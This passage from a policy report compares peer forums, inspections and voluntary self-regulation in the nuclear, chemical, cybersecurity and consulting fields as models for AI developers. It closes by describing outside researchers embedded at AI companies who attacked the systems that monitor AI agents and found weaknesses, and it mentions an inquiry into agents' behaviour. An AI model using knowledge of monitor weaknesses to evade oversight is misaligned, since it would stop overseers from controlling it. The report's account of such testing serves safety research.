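The improvements are only loosely comparable, because the researchers asked different questions and some samples were more varied than others. Still, the gap between peer groups and consulting is wide enough to suggest that peer contact alone changes firms less. The peer groups also took much less time, with twelve half-day meetings in Nanchang compared with roughly a hundred consulting sessions in Colombia.

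For the consulting programmes, it is possible to work out a rough cost for each percentage point of improvement in management:

group: $10,500 / 8.5 ≈ $1,200

individual: $28,950 / 9.6 ≈ $3,000

India: $75,000 / 26 ≈ $2,900, or $9,600 at the full market price.

If half of the gain from group consulting was due to a background trend, group consulting would cost about $2,500 per point and lose most of its advantage. In the addiction trial, adding meetings to coaching nearly tripled the cost because each clinic kept its own coach. In Colombia, the programme was cheaper because meetings replaced most of the individual help.

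These sums leave out most of the cost to the firms. Cai and Szeidl estimate that the Nanchang meetings cost a total of 117,000 yuan per firm (nearly $19,000), of which 98,000 was the manager's time. The estimated gain in annual profit was still more than twice as large. A forum for AI developers would also cost little to run, but the attendees' time would be expensive if they were senior enough to change anything.

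In both peer programmes, firms could see much of one another's work. In Nanchang they toured the host's premises, and in Colombia they discussed one another's plans and looked at pictures of the results. Unlike Keystone, neither programme relied on a monthly comparison of everyone's figures. Meetings may not have to be in person. Iacovone and colleagues cite a trial by Asiedu and colleagues in which weekly online meetings over 16 weeks, without consultants, improved management and profits over one year. In that trial, as in Nanchang, finding suppliers and customers among the other members was an important part of the benefit.

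The Colombian firms risked little by being open, because the organisers did not put direct competitors in the same group. This was easy, since one firm made fenders and another made paint. Nobody could separate frontier developers this way, because there are so few of them and they sell similar products. Members of a group that included other kinds of company would have less to hide from each other, but they would have fewer problems in common.

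Trust between firms can serve other purposes too. When the Colombian government restricted imports of a raw material that several firms in the programme used, four of them worked together to contest the restriction.

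## The nuclear industry's institute of inspectors and visiting peers

A bad accident at one American nuclear plant could turn the public and the government against the owners of all of them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a forum with several hundred staff. INPO helps its members put practices in place, inspects them, and puts pressure on those that fall behind.

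### A warning that didn't reach Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. Pressure in the cooling system fell, but a gauge showed the water level rising. The operators apparently trusted the gauge and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious happened.

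Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. They cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the core was badly damaged.

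Several people had seen the danger, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote that the Davis-Besse event would probably have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer there asked for clearer instructions to operators, but his warning "fell between the cracks". An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out the operators' likely mistake in January 1978. An engineer at another power company raised it with the manufacturer that April and waited nine months for a reply. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator warned the plants. The manufacturer also hadn't told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its reactors.

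A forum could have passed on the warning, but Three Mile Island might not have acted on it without someone to make it do so. The Kemeny Commission found that analysts without nuclear training screened the reports that came in from other plants, and that a report could take several months to reach the right person. The member of the training department who reviewed the reports often left them for several more months because he had other work. Operators got one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants. A relief valve had even stuck open at the same reactor a year before the accident, and the company had responded by installing the misleading light.

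### How the warning would travel today

The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the plant owners founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. INPO describes its current methods in a chapter it wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

If the Davis-Besse valve stuck open this year, the plant would have to enter the event in a shared database, within six business days for the most urgent category of event. INPO's analysts would judge how serious it was and compare it with earlier reports, which should reveal the other stuck valves. They could then send every member a report at one of four levels. Level 3 and 4 reports only inform members. Level 1 and 2 reports can follow a single serious event or a worsening trend, and members must act on their recommendations.

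Each plant would then work out what the recommendations meant for its own equipment, procedures and training. The next INPO team to visit would check whether the changes had worked and watch control room crews handle a simulated emergency, such as one involving a stuck valve. A plant that had rewritten its manual without retraining anyone would probably do badly in the simulator.

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Full reviews usually involve 18 to 25 experts and alternate with visits by smaller teams, whose size depends on how well the plant has been doing. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, reports that evaluation teams at the time spent two weeks studying a plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and discussing their report. INPO discouraged checklists because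 they encourage people to tick boxes.

If the crews did badly, the plant could ask INPO for help, or INPO could suggest it. Weaker plants get priority. A help visit usually brings in someone from another plant who does the same job particularly well. The visitors leave a written report, which in most cases includes a plan for improvement.

The table sorts INPO's main activities by role.

| Activity | Detail | Role |
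|---|---|---|
| Shared database, workshops and meetings | More than 4,000 people attend over 100 events in an average year | Platform |
| Help visits | INPO staff and experts from other plants | Facilitation |
| Continuous monitoring | One INPO leader follows about six plants, discusses problems with managers and helps plan improvements | Assessment and facilitation |
| Plant evaluations | About every two years, ending in a grade from 1 to 5 | Assessment |
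| Accreditation of training | A separate board renews it every six years and can withdraw it | Assessment and pressure |
| Grades shown to chief executives, insurance, suspension | INPO can also take its concerns to a company's board | Pressure |

Plants also get comparative data between visits. They submit figures every month, and the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes an online platform where a plant with several reactors can view its results as a whole or by reactor.

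### Staff who go home again

INPO has about 375 employees, of whom about 305 are permanent and the rest are on loan. Most of those on loan come from American power companies and stay for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected members to supply about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, or roughly 30 for each of its 22 members. Its yearly budget is about $110 million, mostly from members' dues.

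This is far more help than most of the health programmes could offer. In 2010 INPO had a budget of $99 million and served 66 sites, which works out at

$99 million / 66 = $1.5 million per site.

Matching Michigan had two nurses to visit more than 200 intensive care units. The sum for INPO covers inspections and other services as well as facilitation, so it is an upper limit on the direct help each site received.

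Employees on loan can also carry practices between plants. In 2011 a typical evaluation team was one-third permanent staff, one-third people on long loans, and one-third people borrowed for that visit from companies not being inspected. Inspectors averaged four or five evaluations a year. At that rate, an engineer on loan for 18 to 24 months would take part in six to ten evaluations and see how other plants solved the problems she dealt with at her own plant.

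When a loaned employee returns, she already knows her plant's equipment and colleagues. This partly avoids Cohen and Levinthal's objection that outsiders don't know a firm well enough to help it. But she may return to a manager with no interest in what she learned, as some facilitators in the nursing homes did. Researchers could compare plants that lend many employees with plants that lend few, though better-run plants may find it easier to spare people.

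INPO matches industry salaries so that it can hire permanent inspectors who know at least as much as the people they inspect. Government agencies often can't pay that much. An institute for AI developers would find it even harder to match salaries, because the companies it inspected could offer its best engineers much more money.

### Grades, chief executives and insurance

INPO grades every plant from 1, the best, to 5. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO's president took the chief executives of the member companies into a private room once a year and showed them every plant's grade. At the time, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant shut down, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, in front of a larger audience,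 INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

These chief executives know whose plant is worst, whereas Keystone's intensive care units saw only anonymous figures for the other units. The executives can also order changes at their own companies. Some lend staff to the weakest plants, because an accident at one plant could hurt them all.

Plants with better grades also pay lower insurance premiums. Most of the industry insures its own plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by its members. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably risk losing its cover. By 2011 no company had tried. At that time the insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies. Members have since authorised INPO to give the insurer copies of the evaluation reports.

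Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and tough private reviews, not to federal authority or costly penalties. Michael Morris, who then chaired a company that owned a nuclear plant, said the executives' involvement was the key. But the executives may have cared so much about INPO's grades partly because a company that ignored INPO could face higher insurance premiums and a regulator with the power to close its plant.

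### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known use of pressure was at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and described the problems as longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. Three Mile Island Alert campaigns against the industry, but the oil spill commission also reports that INPO found serious problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job.

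INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response. It scheduled more inspections, met the company's officials and wrote letters about its concerns, but the plant still didn't improve enough. The regulator then ordered the company to shut the plant. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts that INPO had convened condemned it as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

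*Changing Business as Usual* presents the Peach Bottom case as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real power. The order of events suggests that INPO's inspections and private pressure were not enough on their own to fix the plant. INPO saw the problem early and kept raising it, but more than three years passed between its warning and the change of management, and by then the company was losing income because the plant was closed. INPO's verdict on the restart plan mattered because the company needed the regulator's permission to reopen.

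The regulator, the NRC, had not been especially vigilant either. In 1985 one of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC did not charge the plant with a safety violation. In 1987 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained that the NRC had ordered a few plants to shut down but not others with similar problems. INPO may therefore have been most useful for providing expert criticism that a hesitant regulator could act on.

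### What the industry's improvement can tell us

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, and emergency shutdowns became much less common. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, Rees calls the change in the industry's safety standards and management extraordinary and describes INPO as a powerful force behind it.

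But every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO since the beginning, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Other changes could also each explain part of the improvement. The regulator tightened its demands after the accident, operators gained experience, and some power companies began to face competition, which gave them a reason to keep their reactors running. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the regulator's interventions with restoring a good safety culture at several plants, though it also accuses the NRC of having a poor safety culture itself.

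*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 MIT study that modelled the effects of INPO's work and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can show how INPO might have produced these improvements, but it can't replace a comparison with plants that INPO did not work with.

The absence of another serious accident is weaker evidence than it sounds. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). About 100 reactors have since run for more than 40 years, which adds roughly 4,000 reactor-years. If the risk had stayed exactly the same throughout and there was one accident in the whole period, the chance that it fell in the early part would be

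400 / (400 + 4,000) ≈ 9%.

The risk could therefore have stayed the same, though this is unlikely. Even if it did fall, we can't tell from the calculation whether INPO, the regulator or experience reduced it.

INPO says that it issued recommendations when engineering failures became more common in 2014, and that performance improved immediately. It says the same happened with operating errors two years later. But INPO acts when figures are unusually bad, and such figures tend to improve anyway. If a type of fault occurs twice a year on average, purely by chance, it will occur five or more times in about 5% of years. If INPO tracks 20 such types of fault, about one of them will look alarming each year and then return to normal, whether or not anybody acts.

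The record on generators is harder to explain by luck. Over several years, emergency shutdowns caused by generator problems rose from an average of two a year to about five, and in 2004 INPO started sending teams of specialists to plants. It stopped once the figures improved, then resumed monitoring in 2016 because some generator systems were causing trouble again. Plants may have relaxed after the visits stopped, as organisations in other fields did when their support ended, but ageing equipment could also have caused the new problems.

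Serious problems have also escaped notice despite INPO's inspections. Davis-Besse had another serious problem in 2002, when workers discovered that the lid of its reactor vessel had badly corroded. More than 20 years of shared reports and evaluations hadn't prevented this. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* lists the industry's response, which included more inspections, more research and new efforts to improve safety culture at each plant. INPO also created a programme of visits to look for leaks and corrosion.

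INPO keeps its evaluations confidential because employees speak more openly if they know outsiders won't read what they say. When it shares a lesson from one plant with the others, it removes the plant's name. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with good grades later have fewer accidents. INPO could publish how many of its mandatory recommendations plants had carried out by the first check, without naming any plant.

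The best-informed sources on INPO also tend to have close ties to it. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He worked at INPO as an executive on loan before he joined the commission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. He may be right, and few people know both organisations as well. But he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. INPO works partly because the regulator is also watching the industry, so cutting those inspections may make INPO less effective.

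### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

Nuclear operators founded a worldwide counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident. According to INPO's *our history*, WANO has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

Although the owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant belonged to WANO, it had not protected the plant against a tsunami as large as the one that caused three reactors to melt down in 2011. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that also covered plants' readiness for severe emergencies. INPO, which runs the Atlanta centre, began continuously monitoring that centre's foreign plants in 2019. Those plants have also volunteered to follow INPO's rules on closer supervision of weak performers.

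WANO became more demanding after Fukushima, as the American industry had after Three Mile Island. Earlier sharing had failed to prevent either disaster. Nobody can yet tell whether the stricter reviews have made plants safer, for the same reason that the American record is hard to interpret. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report, increasingly complex American export controls have reduced the information that INPO can send to WANO. Similar controls could restrict what American and Chinese AI developers share in a joint forum.

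### Would the same institute work for AI developers?

INPO members have money at stake in one another's accidents. American law requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at any plant in the country causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. They also share the cost of damage to one another's plants through a mutual insurer. And they expect an accident to have political consequences even in other countries. The Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, led Germany to phase out nuclear power. Similar fears led the chemical industry to adopt common safety codes.

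AI developers have no comparable arrangement. If one developer's model caused a disaster, its competitors might face stricter laws and lose customers' trust, but they would not have to pay for the damage and might even gain that developer's customers. Governments could give developers a stronger common interest in safety by requiring them to insure one another, although insurers would struggle to set premiums for kinds of accidents that have never happened.

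A shared reputation may not be enough to make new nuclear companies join INPO. Camacho reported that, in April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the government would oversee small reactors. Many of these companies have no working reactor to lose, and few have seen INPO save anybody money. Another company said it hoped to join within the year, so some may only be waiting until they have a plant to run.

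Power companies compete less with one another than frontier AI developers do, and they have less to hide from a visiting competitor. Many sell electricity in separate regions, so a customer in Ohio usually can't switch to a better-run reactor in Georgia. Some now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information, but they keep data on power markets private. Members aren't allowed to use what they learn from INPO to gain a competitive advantage, and members of the Frontier Model Forum are under a similar restriction.

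Nuclear plants also profit more directly from safety. A reactor that runs 90% of the time sells 50% more electricity than one that runs 60% of the time. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Good maintenance can pay for itself by preventing such shutdowns, while Company A's incident reviews are much less likely to recover their cost.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from reporting to governments. INPO separates the two only partly. It keeps grades from the regulator, but if it learns that a member has broken federal rules, it tells the member to report the violation and makes sure that the regulator hears of it if the member doesn't. Members have kept sharing detailed reports for decades under this rule. They had little choice, since the regulator and the insurer expected them to take part, so companies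 in a purely voluntary forum might react differently.

Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of a mature technology. They can put a crew in a simulator, simulate a stuck valve, and compare the crew's actions with a response that engineers agree is right. AI developers still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe, and a method that works on one model may fail on its successor. INPO took a few years to study what needed inspecting before it set up its inspection process. An AI equivalent, such as the planned Standards Authority, could begin with what inspectors can already check, like whether a company reviewed each training incident and finished the repairs before restarting the run.

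## Voluntary sharing in the chemical industry and in cybersecurity

The nuclear industry's institute can call on inspectors, an insurer and a regulator. Two other American programmes have had much less to rely on and come close to being only platforms for sharing information. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, gave companies codes of good practice and for years let them report on their own progress. Automated Indicator Sharing, a government data feed, distributes technical signs of cyberattacks and lets recipients decide what to do about them.

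### What Responsible Care required

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people in industry polls did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme and required every member to take part.

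King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how the programme worked in its first decade. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, emergency planning with neighbours, transport, and customers' safe use of products. Companies had to organise these practices, but the codes did not specify the results they should achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste and releases, for example, but each chose its own target, so a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper.

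The association held thousands of meetings a year, where members could compare methods and stronger companies could put pressure on weaker ones. Each company assessed its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had expelled none. It had begun what one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, contacting slow members and offering help.

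A campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, tested the programme by telephone in 1992. It called 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. That comes to

0.58 × 0.17 ≈ 0.10,

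or about one plant in ten.

### Comparing members with other chemical companies

American plants above a certain size must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used these reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

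A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They divided the amount released by the size of an accidental spill that requires emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released two pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would therefore score

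2 / 1 + 10,000 / 5,000 = 4.

They then predicted each plant's score from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that released more than predicted counted as a poor performer.

Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study, so researchers who looked only at members would probably have credited the programme. But members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-member firms' yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points, while the rise among members was only

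10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 points.

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by directing critics' attention to companies outside the programme.

They are less sure that membership slowed companies down. When they compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, the estimated effect of membership on relative improvement was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This method relies only on firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

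### Why a poor performer might want to join

Firms were also more likely to join the programme if they released more pollution than predicted for their size and branch, or if their branch was more polluting. Economists call this adverse selection, in which a programme attracts poor performers because they have the most to gain from its reputation. Health insurance has a similar problem, since people who expect to be ill have the best reason to buy it.

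Membership in Responsible Care could work as a kind of insurance for a polluting company, which could cite it after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. If outsiders couldn't tell good members from bad ones, the company could get this benefit without improving. It might even make less effort after joining because critics had turned their attention elsewhere, a danger that economists call moral hazard.

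Membership may also have reduced government scrutiny. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. If a government rewards companies for joining a programme without checking how they perform, the programme becomes more attractive to companies with something to hide.

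The evidence on why companies joined is weaker than the evidence that members were dirtier. Most members in 1990 had presumably joined the trade association before it adopted the Responsible Care codes, so the codes weren't their reason for joining. Firms that joined later were also dirtier than non-members, but so were firms that left. Some poor performers may have joined because they had the most to learn. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

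The Frontier Model Forum shows no clear sign of adverse selection, since its members scored better than other companies on the White House commitments. A safety label that any AI developer could earn by making a promise would be more vulnerable to adverse selection.

### More pollution but fewer accidents?

If dirtier firms join, their slow progress may reflect how hard their plants are to clean up rather than the effect of the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the two by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care then costs the whole company less. Dow's plant in Louisiana is therefore more likely to be in the programme, although its own pollution did not influence the decision.

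The method assumes that clean technology does not spread from New Jersey to Louisiana. This may be wrong, since management practices spread between plants of the same firm in the Indian textile trial. But in the Dow example, the mistake would make Responsible Care look better than it was, because the Louisiana plant would have become cleaner without the programme's help.

Between 1990 and 2000, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% at others. This advantage disappeared after the researchers corrected for self-selection and other differences between plants. In a draft of the study, the 95% range for the programme's effect ran from 2% less air pollution per employee to 12% more. The published version, which covered 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The size of the estimated effect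 therefore depends on the data and method, but both versions make a large reduction unlikely.

The draft also suggests that the effect varied between plants. Membership seemed to worsen performance more at plants that were already relatively clean, while dirtier plants may have benefited from shared methods or pressure from other members. The average effect can therefore hide some useful learning among the poorest performers.

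The same researchers found better results for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, which had 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for self-selection, the researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

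This estimate implies that the same plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, or

4.31 / 1.12 ≈ 3.8

times the rate at non-members' plants. Members' plants tended to be larger and more polluting, so they may well have been more dangerous, but a nearly fourfold difference is a lot to infer from a statistical model. The result was significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for fatal accidents alone could easily be due to chance. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Matching has its own weakness, since it can't correct for dangers missing from the data.

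The larger estimate also depends on an assumption about certain hazardous air pollutants. Clean-air law required some firms to cut these pollutants whether or not they joined the programme, so its pollution code added little to their costs and they joined more often. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assume that the share of these pollutants in a firm's emissions does not itself affect accidents, arguing that equipment for cleaning exhaust air does not stop workers from falling or pressure from building up in a tank. This is reasonable, but plants that handle these pollutants could be more or less dangerous in other ways.

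If both findings are right, the difference probably comes from what companies gained. Preventing an accident lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and managers can often make a plant safer by giving safety more attention. Responsible Care gave them reasons to do so. Chief executives signed the annual reports, plants audited their own safety, and leaders of stronger companies pressed weaker ones at quarterly regional meetings. Reducing pollution usually required new equipment or a redesigned process, and a company gained little from cutting releases that no law limited.

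On this account, peer pressure worked when the practice already benefited the company and cost little. Company A's incident reviews are more like pollution control in this respect. A practice that prevents embarrassing failures of a company's own product may spread more easily through a forum.

Some companies were also better able to use what they heard. King and Lenox cite Nash and Howard's study of 16 plants, which found that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had an environmental programme. Information also flowed more easily among those firms. As Cohen and Levinthal would predict, companies with little existing knowledge may benefit the least from meetings alone.

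### Compulsory certification

The association first tried having companies review one another. From 1996, people from other chemical firms examined members' management at headquarters and individual plants. These reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the Public Interest Research Group repeated its telephone test in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

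In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent outsiders, which took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. By then, according to Li and colleagues, the association had recognised that government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements and that some companies were distancing themselves from it.

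Certification made no clear difference to accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, made a similar comparison of emissions at 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect either.

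These results count against a simple version of the enforcement claim. But the outsiders certified management practices, and a well-managed company can still set itself modest pollution targets. Members also knew about the requirement from 2002, so some may have improved before it took effect, which would make certification look less useful than it was. Serious accidents are rare enough that a modest benefit could go unnoticed.

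There may also have been little room left to improve safety. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that membership in Responsible Care did not itself significantly reduce accidents between 1995 and 2010, although the earlier study had found a reduction. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its first years, or that non-members later caught up. If non-members caught up by copying members' methods, Responsible Care would have spread good practice, but a comparison between the two groups would not show it.

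King later argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. More successful programmes also tend to include forums where members can discuss and revise the rules. The certification studies tested adding one of these elements, so their results neither contradict nor support his argument.

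### How a cyber warning reaches another organisation

The US government started Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to let organisations exchange warnings about cyberattacks in real time, according to the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists. The warnings consist of "indicators", technical traces of an attack such as the internet address a malicious program contacts. Participants can also share defensive measures. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs the system and upgraded it in March 2022.

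Suppose security staff at a hospital find a program sending patients' files to an unfamiliar address. If the hospital takes part in the feed, it can send the address to the agency in a machine-readable record. The agency's system passes the record to other participants, including a bank. The bank's software can then search its traffic for the address and block any future connection.

The search takes seconds, but if the software finds a match, an engineer at the bank has to locate the infected computer and work out what the attacker took. The engineer may also have to decide whether to block the address, because attackers sometimes use servers that also host legitimate websites. If the record contains only the address, the engineer can't tell whether blocking it would protect the bank or just cut off its customers.

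### A feed with fewer users and less to read

The feed grew at first. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of participants outside the federal government rose by 13% in 2019 and 2020 (DHS OIG, 2022), and the agency said it was sharing more indicators. But the audit found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity, *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*).

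The inspector general's 2024 audit found a steep decline. The Record reports that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The loss of participants can't account for most of that. The feed kept 135 / 304 ≈ 44% of its participants but only 7% of its volume, so the average volume per participant fell to

0.07 / 0.44 ≈ 16%

of its earlier level.

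The auditors attributed the fall largely to one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. They blamed the loss of participants partly on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supply data. They also criticised missing information about the programme's funding. The SANS Institute disputes part of the audit's account.

The total volume was therefore a poor measure of how many organisations were sharing. It could have been high even if most participants contributed nothing, and it fell sharply when one of them left. The Frontier Model Forum would have the same problem if it published only the total number of jailbreaks its six members shared.

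The inspector general had recognised early on that the feed needed people as well as software, and recommended hiring staff to improve training and outreach (DHS OIG, 2020). Those staff would have been facilitators if they had visited participants and helped them connect the feed to their own defences, but if they had only recruited more participants, they would have been expanding the platform.

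DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reported in September that CISA had met the requirements of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind the feed. But CISA had no final plan for the feed after the Act, which was due to expire at the end of that month. Since then, the feed's legal basis has depended on Congress renewing the law, so companies deciding whether to spend engineers' time on the feed have had little assurance about how long it will last.

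Official audits also appear long after the events they cover. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, published in April 2026, examined sharing in 2023 and 2024. An agency can meet its legal duties while its feed shrinks, so a favourable compliance audit doesn't show that anybody is better protected.

### Where a warning can fail

The hospital's warning could fail to protect the bank for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy.

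| Problem | In the example | Evidence from the feed | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little shared | The hospital never reports the address | Volume fell by 93% in two years | Recruit contributors and deal with their security concerns |
| Material too poor to use | The bank gets the address but no explanation of the attack | Auditors found that quality was not always adequate | Have analysts check the reports and add context |
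| Nobody to act | The report is clear, but the bank's only security engineer is busy | Counts of participants and indicators can't show this | Give recipients staff or practical help |

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the agency doubled the number of indicators without improving them, the bank's engineer would have more to sort through and might start ignoring the feed. At Three Mile Island, reports from other plants had sat unread for months.

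An industry exchange that employs analysts, such as the financial industry's, could improve the threat indicators its members share. An analyst might discover that three banks had reported the same attack, remove a harmless address, and explain which computers to check first. This would save each member from doing the same work, which would help small banks with few specialists the most. But a bank with nobody to check its computers would still need help. Researchers could test what the analysts add by sending some members the raw indicators and others the edited version, then counting how many infected computers each group found and repaired.

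A frontier AI developer is less likely than a small bank to lack the skill to adopt shared safety practices. Its problem is more likely to be the one Responsible Care seems to have had with pollution, where companies had codes and meetings but too little to gain from acting on them. Better data would not solve that problem, and neither would a facilitator the company did not want to let in.

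## Outside staff inside AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside researchers work on their premises, using company computers and internal systems. Outside testing began earlier. OpenAI, for instance, has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. But outside testers learn little about how the company works. A researcher working near the engineers might notice that they aren't following a written practice, and might help them carry it out. So far the companies have invited most of these researchers to look for problems and hardly any to help put better practices in place.

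### The first placements

The earliest placements were short. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, in an exercise METR published in March. OpenAI ran a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

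These two researchers also found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected the safeguards it uses in production. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they reported on the pilot in October.

The July attack on Hugging Face led to another visit. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, trying to understand what the company's agents had done.

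Anthropic went further on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team had six people. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. The table compares three of the placements, using his quotations and CNA's reports.

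| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Time | Three weeks, July to August | From October | Four months, under the November agreement |
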